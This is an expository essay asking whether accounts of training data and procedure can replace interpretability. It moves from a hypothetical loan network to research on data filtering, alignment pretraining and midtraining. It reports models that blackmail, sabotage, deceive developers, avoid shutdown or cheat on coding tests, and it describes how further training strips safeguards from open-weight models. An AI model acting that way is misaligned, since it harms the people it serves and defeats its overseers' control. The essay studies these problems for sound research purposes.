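# Whether control over training data and procedure can substitute for model interpretability

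## The question and what an explanation is asked to do

A deep neural network is a computer program whose outputs depend on a large set of numbers called weights. People choose the training examples, the measure of error to reduce and the method for reducing it, and an automatic procedure then sets the weights. Lenders and hospitals use such networks, and chatbots run on very large ones. Nobody can yet give a full and intelligible account of what a large network computes.

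People can try to explain a trained model's behaviour in two ways. A process explanation cites the data, the objective, the rest of the training procedure and the reasons people had for those choices. A model explanation cites what the finished model computes. The dispute is over whether a process explanation is enough when nobody has a model explanation. One side claims that a good process explanation is enough, both for science and for the people a model affects. The other side claims that it cannot replace knowledge of what the finished model computes, at least where a mistake would do serious harm.

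### How training sets the weights

A hypothetical lender wants to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. It has records of 400,000 old loans. Each record contains sixty facts about the borrower (such as income, card balance and months in the current job) and a label, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not.

The lender first picks an architecture, the layout of the network. The network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) say that the architecture defines a set of possible functions, one for every setting of the weights, and that training searches this set. The lender's network is tiny by current standards. With sixty inputs, two layers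 of 200 neurons and a single output, it has 52,200 weights, not counting some constant terms.

The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are noise. A loss function then scores each prediction against the label. Under squared loss, for instance, an output of 0.2 for a borrower who did default costs (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, while an output of 0.9 costs only 0.01. What training tries to lower is the average over all *n* loans:

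$$R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* stands for the facts about a borrower, *y* for the label, *w* for the weights, *f* for the network with those weights and *L* for the loss. In gradient descent, the usual method, the computer works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average loss, adjusts all the weights together by small amounts in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule about card balances. The developers then run the network on a test set of loans they kept out of training, and if it does badly, they change the settings and train again.

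The same loop, at a much larger scale, produces the models behind chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage of weeks or months in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, they turn this general model into a usable product by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs they want. Developers also make many other decisions, from how to filter the data to when to stop.

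### Visible and still not understood

Full access to a neural network does not bring an understanding of how it works. Anyone who has the network's file can print out every weight and follow the arithmetic from input to output, which Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, calls a "mathematical glass box". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers can repeat any experiment on a network exactly and alter the network at any point, which almost no natural scientist can do with their subject. But Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that although fewer than 100 lines of code, which students readily understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects, nobody can say how the millions of resulting weights distinguish a cat from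 a dog.

Size is only part of the trouble. Zerilli points out that a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, can be inspected even when it is too long to hold in mind, because a reader can take it one term at a time. In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on thousands of others. A short time in the current job may raise one borrower's score and barely change another's.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that one neuron tends to respond to several kinds of thing, so single neurons are mostly not the meaningful parts researchers once hoped they were. A network's method can also differ from the one a person would use. The paper describes a small network trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2). A person would carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal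 into waves, and researchers recognised this only in retrospect.

Stein and Raidl separate "prediction opacity", not knowing what patterns a finished network encodes, from "learning opacity", not understanding how and why the weights changed during training. Designers with full access to a training run can still face learning opacity. So a process explanation records choices and the reasons for them, not how each of the 52,200 weights reached its value. The lender could know every detail of its training recipe without understanding how the recipe led to these particular weights.

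### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a trained model computes and why it produces its outputs. Researchers pursue it in quite different ways, and much of the misunderstanding in this field comes from treating those ways as the same.

The simplest is to avoid the opaque network and build an interpretable model, one whose form a person can follow directly. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, gives the example of a generalized additive model, which adds up one separate curve per input:

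$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The lender could print sixty such curves and read each of them. This model passes the test for intelligibility that Weld proposes, which is whether a person can predict how a change in one input will change the output. But models of this sort may predict less well than a deep network.

A post hoc explanation leaves the network unchanged. After training, a separate method produces a simplified account of the network's output. The method might fit a simple formula to the network's outputs for people much like a given applicant, or search for a small change to her file that would have reversed the result. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare the simplified formulas to Newtonian physics, which works well within a range and misleads outside it, and they complain that users seldom learn where a formula's range ends.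 Weld asks how a user can know that the simplified account has left out nothing important, since it differs by design from the way the network operates.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal features and computations that cause a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is that an explanation should match the network's intermediate steps, not only its final output. Researchers are some way from meeting that standard for large models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, found the work still limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the field has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks and has less often explained how and why they formed. So even a complete diagram of the mechanism in the lender's network might not explain why training produced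 it rather than another.

### One refusal and three demands

Suppose a woman applies to the invented lender for a loan. The network estimates her risk of default at 11 percent, the lender's limit is 8 percent, and the lender refuses her. Someone who asks for an explanation may want any of three things.

- *Why did the network give this output in this case?* The applicant wants to know what it was about her.
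- *Why does the network behave in this way in general?* An engineer wants to know what it responds to across all applicants, including people unlike any in the old files.
- *Is the lender justified in using it?* A regulator may ask this, and so may the applicant.

Sharkey and colleagues recount that the first two questions have driven separate lines of research, and that mechanistic interpretability grew out of the question about general behaviour. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish justification from both recourse and challenges to single decisions. Justification concerns the use of the model for everyone it will be used to assess, and it covers fairness and legitimacy as well as reliability. The developers and the institution bear the burden of showing reliability, whereas a refused applicant who wants to contest her own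 result has to find the error herself.

Here is a short process explanation the lender might give:

> We trained the network on 400,000 loans we granted between 2015 and 2022. We counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. Before training, we removed the columns for sex, ethnicity and postcode because we do not want those facts to affect anyone's result.

And here is a short model explanation:

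> We declined your loan because your card balance is 85 percent of its limit and you have been in your job for four months. If your balance had been under half the limit and everything else the same, your score would have been 7 percent and we would have approved the loan.

The process explanation does not help the applicant who wants to know about her own case, because it applies equally to the next person, whom the lender approved. It partly explains the network's general behaviour. The scores reflect how this lender's own borrowers fared, so an engineer would expect them to be unreliable for kinds of people the lender rarely accepted, but she could not say which patterns the network learned. The explanation is most useful for justification, because it lets people see the lender's choices and object to them. Someone might argue that 90 days is too strict, or that other columns reveal a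 person's postcode. But it is not enough to justify the system, because it does not show how often the network is right.

The model explanation answers the applicant if it is true to the network, but it is one answer among several. Huang and Grote stress that many such "if only" statements usually hold at once (a longer time in the job might also have reversed the result), and an institution can choose the one that suits it. The explanation is nearly useless for questions about the network's general behaviour. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that a local explanation covers only the segment of the model relevant to one decision and gives no evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable. For the same reason, it does little to justify the network's use. It could still count heavily against a particular decision. If the fact that tipped the decision had been one the lender may not consider,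 Huang and Grote would let the applicant demand a review on that ground.

Both are deliberately brief. A complete mechanistic account would explain a great deal about general behaviour, and a full training record would run to hundreds of pages.

### Explaining, controlling and testing

Control over a network is the ability to make it behave as people want, and people can have that ability without being able to explain the network's behavior. The lender's developers could swap data in and out until the complaints stopped, without knowing why. An auditor who reads the training records may be able to explain much of the network's behavior without being able to change it. Control over training matters to the dispute because the people who chose the data and procedure are the ones who can report those choices and give reasons for them.

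Some writers use "control" more broadly. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, says that scientists control a tool to the extent that two conditions hold. "Tracking" requires that the tool's behavior conform to the standards of their field, and "tracing" requires that at least one of them can tell, in the field's own terms, how its result came about. Control in this sense already includes some understanding. The narrower sense is better here because the broader one would settle part of the dispute by definition.

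Testing compares a model's outputs with what really happened, and it requires no knowledge of the training data, the training procedure or the model's internals. Huang and Grote argue that the comparison can be trusted only if the test set is large enough and the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet. The two distributions often differ. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in the world. The lender cannot avoid a version of this problem, because it can test only on loans it granted, and nobody knows whether the people it turned away would have paid.

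Testing also differs from checking an explanation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes reliability, a match between the model's predictions and the outcomes, from faithfulness, a match between an explanation and the model. A network can therefore be reliable without any explanation, and a perfectly faithful explanation may describe a network that predicts badly. Both sides of the dispute rely on tests, but a good test record is a third source of assurance, and neither side can count it as support for the kind of explanation it favours.

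### What it would take to substitute

A substitute has to do the same job. It need not carry the same information, so the bar differs with the demand.

To explain a single decision, a process explanation would have to identify what distinguished this applicant from the people the lender approved, precisely enough for her to spot a mistake. General remarks about the training data cannot do that, but linking her score to particular past loans might, if the link were sound.

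For general behaviour, someone who knew the training data and procedure would have to predict what the network does on untried inputs about as well as someone who knew its mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They also concede that their field still has much progress to make. The standard for a process explanation therefore depends on whether it is compared with the model explanation researchers hope to have one day or the partial one they can produce now. It could fall well short of the first and still be better than the second.

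To justify using the network, the lender's reasons for its data, its definition of default and its exclusions, together with its test results, would have to be sufficient without an examination of the network's internals. A process explanation might meet this standard without explaining any individual score. Whether it would also meet the lender's legal duties to the woman it refused is a separate question.

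## What people decide when a network is trained, and how firmly each decision holds

A process explanation cites people's choices, so it can explain a model's behaviour only as far as those choices determined it. Some choices determine a great deal, but others only make a behaviour more likely, and a later choice can undo them. Work on explainable AI has mostly overlooked these choices. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual methods for explaining single predictions but not the decisions upstream, and call for explanations of the data, the analysis set-up and the learning process as well.

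### Choosing and preparing the data

Developers have to decide what data to collect and what to discard. The weights can respond only to what was collected. For example, the lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. Filtering narrows the data further. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a language model on almost no text about artificial intelligence, so they removed every document that matched a list of terms about AI or about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3 percent of the main training text. Anyone with the list can tell roughly what was removed, but not what the model learned about machines from the other 90 percent.

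Preprocessing converts raw material into a form a network can take in. For a language model, that means cutting text into tokens (words or pieces of words), removing duplicates and choosing a layout. These choices fix the form of the material but not how the model will use it, though the form can matter more than one would expect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, rewrote documents about Claude's intended values as chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the plain documents did better than those trained on the chats, both on tests of factual recall and on tests of whether they made things up. The researchers suspect that the chat version also taught the model that the assistant is the sort of character who invents answers.

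The lender's 90-day rule for labelling loans determines what counts as a default, but not which facts about borrowers the network will use to predict one. Labelling also requires suitable data. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six public collections of paired chatbot responses for pairs in which one response clearly served a given value better, and repeated this for each of 66 values. They found too few pairs for 17 of the values, so they left those values out of this part of the training.

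Developers then decide how much of each source to use, and when. They may train a language model on general web text first and finish the base model on a smaller, better selection, a stage called midtraining. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the format of the coming tests. This order determines what the model trains on last, but not how much of the earlier material will still show in its behaviour.

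### The objective, the network and the settings

The objective in the base stage of training a language model is usually a penalty for predicting the next token badly, and in later stages it may be a score for a whole answer. The objective sets what training pushes towards but leaves open how the model gets there. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the choice of objective can make a large difference to a model's behaviour. They trained models on documents about shipping clerks who assign crews by a charter of fairness rules and ignore price. They then trained the same models on cases where the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the objective was to copy worked answers, the model later followed the charter more often than a comparison model did, with an uplift of 34 percent. When the objective was to earn a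 reward for picking the right crew, the difference was 8 percent, and both models leaned towards the cheaper crew.

The architecture determines which functions a network can compute, but not which of them training will produce. Size alone can determine whether a choice of data has any effect. Baines and colleagues found that the shipping documents made no difference, at any dose they tried, to the behaviour of their smallest model, which had about 4 billion weights. People can also control a network through its layout. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications) to separate modules of a language model, which an operator can switch on or off.

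Settings such as the learning rate govern how far each correction goes. In the simplest form of gradient descent, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla R_B(w_t)$$

where ∇*R* is the slope of the average loss on a small batch *B* of examples and η is the learning rate. Developers choose η, the size of the batch and the number of passes through the data. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train missing knowledge back into a model, they used a learning rate of 0.00002 and 16 passages per step, each up to 2,048 tokens long. That is about 33,000 tokens a step, so 10,000 steps come to roughly 300 million tokens. What such settings leave open is whether others would have given a different result, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a different attack might have worked better than theirs.

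### Post-training

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, count 48 ways of adapting an existing model. They point out that "fine-tuning" may mean changing every weight, freezing some layers or training a small add-on. A lender that reports only that it "fine-tuned" a purchased model therefore does not disclose how much of the model it could have changed.

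The simplest method is to train on worked examples, which specify what the model should do in the situations shown but leave open what it will do elsewhere. Even in similar situations, the examples can have limited effect. Kutasov and colleagues studied an earlier Claude model that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in staged dilemmas when doing so would serve its assigned goal. They collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced very similar dilemmas and avoided such misconduct. Training on these lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example responses also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

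Preference tuning uses comparisons instead. People, or another model, mark which of two responses is better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. This fixes a ranking of the responses in the set but leaves open which of their many differences the model will take up. To see what else such training changes, Liu and colleagues tuned separate models on 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values and measured how far adherence to other values moved. If the base model scores *a*, between 0 and 1, for siding with some value in test dilemmas, and the tuned model scores *a*′, the change is

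$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A value of 0.5 means that tuning closed half the remaining gap, and −1 means that the tuned model never sides with the value. The researchers tried to predict these changes before training, for both preference tuning and worked examples. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the patterns of internal activity associated with the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. So someone who knew only which value the developers had trained could have predicted little about the side effects.

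In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers fix the scoring rule and the situations, but not what the model learns from earning the score. Small features of the situations can matter. Anthropic's safety training had been almost entirely chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues kept the same requests, added descriptions of tools that were no help in answering them, and varied the standing instructions. Misconduct in the staged dilemmas fell substantially. A process explanation written before that test could easily have left out the tools as irrelevant.

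Some developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour in *Claude's Constitution*, and they say that its content directly shapes that behaviour. In one procedure that Kutasov and colleagues describe, a model rewrites each example response to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Leaving out only this step raised the misconduct rate from 1 percent to 19 percent. Written principles therefore set a standard for producing and judging examples, and publishing them lets outsiders dispute it. A model may still memorise the principles without acting on them, which Kutasov and colleagues call a key risk.

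Developers also save copies of a model during training and pick one to release. Only this choice fixes the weights completely, but it doesn't help explain them. It can affect the model's conduct as well as its accuracy. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), a model trained on accounts of misbehaving AI first improved and then got worse on a test of conduct during reinforcement learning, so a copy from the middle of that run would have scored better than one from either end.

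### Taking knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* contains the best evidence that a decision about data can hold. O'Brien and colleagues focused on models whose weights anyone can download. A user can strip out such a model's safeguards by training it further, usually within several hundred steps. The researchers asked whether it would be harder to teach a model knowledge it had never acquired, using dual-use biology as the test case.

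Their filter had two stages. In the first, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and any training document containing two or more of the terms was sent to the second stage. More than 90 percent of documents passed without needing the second stage. There, a small classifier estimated whether the document was actually about the unwanted material. The researchers had trained this classifier on 198,184 documents labelled by experts or by a language model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list caught, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in the final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage of training and removed about 5 percent of documents there. Classifying documents used less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

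O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, with other text replacing the documents the filter removed. Because the architecture and amount of text were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of removing those documents very well.

WMDP-Bio, the usual test for knowledge of biological threats, consists of multiple-choice questions about related facts that are harmless in themselves. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, so the researchers threw out the questions that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. On another set of 1,076 questions, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests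 of common sense, reading, and general knowledge outside biology.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a strong post-training safeguard that retrains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text and preserve it on harmless text. They also tested a version of circuit breaking with added adversarial training. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice, and filtering did slightly better when the model rated answers one at a time.

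When the researchers trained the models on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models with post-training safeguards. Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged.

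Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a research abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, but no model withstood further training and a supplied abstract together. A chatbot with a search tool could find such text. The researchers reply that an attacker could then use the search tool directly, so the model might add little.

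They also caution against reading too much into the headline figure, because anyone who can run 100 steps of further training can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, since WMDP's documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. These results come from fairly small models taking factual tests, and the same margin may not hold for a model many times larger. O'Brien and colleagues report that another group, Lee and colleagues, reached similar conclusions in 2025 with a different training method and models of at most 500 million weights.

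### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Developers can also choose training data to try to influence how a model behaves. Web text contains a great deal of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and Tice and colleagues suspected that a model prompted to act as an AI assistant might imitate those systems. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch: one on ordinary web text, one on web text with material about AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents. The synthetic documents included news articles, stories and lecture transcripts. In one version they described AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high, and in the other they described AI systems behaving badly.

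The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503, which came from textbook material. Before any post-training, the models picked the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios held back |
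|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 9 percent is weaker evidence by itself, because the added documents covered the situations in the test. The effect was just as strong on the held-back scenarios, which are better evidence. However, both sets of questions used the same two-option format, and the same language model wrote them.

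All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time and the ordinary model 34 percent. The gap was 25 points, down from 36 between the base models. The good examples lowered the average score across seven tests of ability by at most 4 points.

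The timing of the good examples made only a small difference. The finished model had a misalignment rate of 13.2 percent when good examples appeared throughout training, and 15.2 percent when they appeared only in the last 1 percent of base training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, which would have been hard to predict from the training procedure. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but they say they lack clear explanations for several such patterns. Because they chose every intervention themselves and still could not clearly explain the results, this is learning opacity in Stein and Raidl's sense.

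*Alignment Pretraining* reports results from only one model per condition, trained without reinforcement learning. An Alignment Forum summary of the paper adds that when the models were given further harmless training, they drifted back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training. If that is right, the effects of early data can outlast those of the later tuning that seemed to hide them.

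### How the added dispositions fared in later trials

OpenAI ran a harder test of the idea in March 2026. Its researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples and another on the same amount of their bad examples, and gave the third neither. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

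On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On seven sets of chat tests, however, the models trained on good and bad examples usually behaved similarly, and on one set the model trained on bad examples behaved better. On tests where the model acted with tools, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Its researchers used one kind of document at one point in training, and they suggest that different text, more text, or an earlier start might work better.

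Anthropic reports more success with different text. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, none of which resembled the staged dilemmas. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and they report that similar gains persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic is reporting on its own models. Its result is compatible with OpenAI's because the documents, models and later training all differed.

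*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* helps explain why results vary so much, because Baines and colleagues deliberately varied the later training data. In their main experiment, a model of about 110 billion weights went through 190 million tokens of midtraining that included the documents about charter-following clerks, then trained on 8,192 cases in which the charter and the lowest price agreed. When the two conflicted in testing, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the procedure but replaced 164 of the 8,192 cases (2 percent) with ones in which the clerk took the cheap crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent. In the reverse experiment, with documents about profit-seeking clerks, adding a few charter-following cases cut the choice of the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 percent.

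The two charter models were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both could recite the charter, and they claimed about equally often to prefer following rules to making a profit. Anyone relying on a process explanation that listed the 190 million tokens but left out the 164 cases would have predicted the wrong behaviour, and asking the model would not have exposed the error.

The charter documents also had only a partial effect when the later examples agreed with them. In another experiment, the researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in the final stage. The largest model applied the other two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never seen the charter documents. For a model of 27 billion weights, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit shrank further when the researchers also substituted general descriptions for the midtraining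 documents that showed those two clauses being applied.

These experiments use an invented world and mostly a single run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that large developers have better methods than the public ones they copied. The 2 percent result may also be less alarming than it looks, because the other 98 percent of cases fitted both motives equally well, which left the 164 as the only examples in that stage that favoured one motive over the other. A developer whose later examples all favour the intended motive would not see the same reversal.

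### Why knowledge is easier to withhold than conduct is to instil

On this evidence, removing a body of knowledge is a firmer form of control than shaping a disposition. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, so a model without those documents has no other way to get it. Toxicity, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from all sorts of text. They have some support for this hypothesis. They tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and these did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. The results of Tice and colleagues also fit the hypothesis. Removing nearly all text about AI still left a 31 percent rate of misaligned choices, and adding good examples lowered the rate far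 more.

Even within biology, where filtering worked, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't clearly strengthen the safeguard by adding documents full of false information about the hazardous topics. They found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The researchers think the documents may have tuned the model to biology in a way that helped it exploit shortcuts in the tests.

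The difference may arise because restoring missing knowledge requires supplying it, which takes a lot of good text, while changing a model's conduct often only requires tipping it towards something it can already do, for which a few examples may be enough. No single experiment establishes this explanation. The comparison between 10,000 steps and 164 examples is very rough, because the models, the tasks and the opposition were all different. It also covers only durability under further training, and not prompting, where one paragraph gets around a filter at once.

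In a process explanation, then, some of a developer's statements about training support much firmer predictions than others. If the developer says that almost no text on a certain subject went into training, an engineer can predict that the model will do badly on specialised questions about it unless someone supplies the answer, and that this will remain true after a fair amount of further training. If the developer says that it trained the model to put fairness before profit, the engineer needs to know what every later stage of training rewarded, down to the last 2 percent of the examples, and would still want to test the model.

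## The case that training is the best scientific explanation of a network

Some scientists hold that an account of how a network was trained is the best understanding of it anyone has, and perhaps the best anyone will get. Lillicrap and Kording made this case in 2019. They were mainly interested in the brain, and used artificial networks as the easier case. They argued that if scientists who can inspect every weight still cannot say how a network works, neuroscientists should not expect to do better with brains, and might make more progress by asking how brains learn.

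### The argument from compactness

Their argument has three premises and a cautious conclusion:

1. People understand something in a meaningful way only if they have a compact description of it.
2. The code that trains a network is compact, while the trained network consists of millions of weights.
3. For a task that draws on a great deal of detail about the world, the trained network may have no compact description that still does the task.
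4. So, for now, people understand networks best through the objective, the architecture and the learning rule (the method for updating the weights).

The first premise rests mostly on the experience of people who build networks. A short description lets them vary an idea and apply it to new problems. Lillicrap and Kording imagine giving a finished image-recognition network to someone who doesn't know how training works. She could use it to sort photographs into its existing categories but do little else with it, while someone with the training code could build a network for a different task. Lillicrap and Kording admit that people, or other intelligent beings, may one day find ways to reason about things that have no compact description.

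Lillicrap and Kording compare two games to show that some tasks resist compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules in order of priority never loses. Nobody has found anything similar for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books and have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording describe its rules as heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, learning the rest would still improve her play a lot. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each, so a fact that ruled out half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

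The huge number of possible Go games does not rule out a short pattern behind good play. Nim, in which players take counters from piles, also has astronomically many possible games if the piles are large, yet a short calculation in binary arithmetic is enough for perfect play. The evidence against such a pattern in Go is only that nobody has found one.

Their other example, balloons, is more convincing. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and in one famous song they are red. None of these facts follows from the others, so no summary can replace the list. A network that recognises everyday objects has to store a huge number of such facts. Lillicrap and Kording add that researchers who tried to shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand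 the smaller networks either.

Some networks do have compact descriptions, such as the small one that does clock arithmetic. Lillicrap and Kording can accept this case, because they expect people to build good models wherever the world is simple, as with the reflex that steadies the eyes. Lindsay (2020) poses a more serious challenge in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*. She suspects that even networks that process real photographs have simpler descriptions than their full list of weights. She cites a method for finding networks that work just as well with a fraction of the usual weights, and a study in which as many as 95 percent of a model's weights could be predicted from the other 5 percent. But 5 percent of 25 million weights is still 1.25 million numbers. Her examples show that the weights are highly redundant, but not that the networks have descriptions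 a person could follow.

### The data are not compact either

The argument is weakest in its claim that the recipe is compact, because a recipe consists of code and data, and only the code is compact. Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can communicate the data in any straightforward sense. Even if one person described every image and label to another, the listener would not meaningfully understand the whole collection. They observe that the papers on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, deal with this by pointing to the data and then documenting the architecture, loss function, learning rule and optimisation.

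Lillicrap and Kording say that most of the information in a working model comes from the world. The short training code contains nothing about balloons, for example. Lindsay mentions networks that were trained on scenes instead of objects and then predicted activity in a part of the brain that processes scenes. The code can explain what networks trained with it have in common, but most of the explanation for why one behaves differently from another lies in the training data, which nobody can summarise.

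Judged strictly by length, the weights would be a better explanation than the code and data. The lender's records contain 24.4 million entries, more than 450 times the number of weights in its network. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had about 80 tokens of training text for every weight. So the compactness argument supports understanding networks through their code, but a process explanation also needs the data, and the argument cannot by itself justify including it.

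Lindsay asks whether scientists must include all of ImageNet in their account of vision. The alternative would be a set of sufficient statistics, a summary of the data that keeps everything that affects what the network learns. The statistics that vision scientists have mostly studied, such as correlations between simple features of an image, are too crude for recognising objects. Lindsay finds some hope in generative models, which condense a large set of images into a network that can produce new ones. But such a network has millions of weights, so it would compress the data without making them easier to understand.

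More recent work on language gives a partial answer. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, set out to explain why language models represent the months of the year internally as points on a circle. They found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. If *C* is the table of these frequencies for months *i* and *j*, then

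$$C_{ij} = g(i - j)$$

with the difference counted around the year. Any table of this form breaks down into waves that run around the year, and the slowest pair of waves gives month *m* the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

which are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Karkada and colleagues proved that the symmetry determines the geometry in word-embedding models, simple models that give each word a list of numbers based on the words it occurs with. Their predictions also matched large language models. The geometry persisted even when they removed every sentence in which two months appear together. They explain this by a hidden variable that controls the frequencies, which for months is presumably the time of year.

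*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the proof to many other kinds of symmetry and used it to explain why large language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. In these cases, one short statement about the data, rather than millions of sentences, is enough to predict how the model arranges certain concepts. But such arrangements, such as the circle of months, are a very small part of a language model, and nobody has a comparable statement for most of its training text.

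### Studying the training run

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the current version of the case for training in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They regard a finished model as a snapshot of a process and think scientists should ask why the model developed a behaviour, whereas most now ask why it gave a certain output. They complain that developers patch models instead. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but didn't remove the model's bias.

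Biderman and colleagues propose three signs of progress, each harder to achieve than the one before: scientists can predict a property of a model from its training set-up, intervene in a run that is going wrong, and design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want.

Prediction works well for the average loss. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new text follows a power law, for example

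$$L(D) = a\,D^{-b}$$

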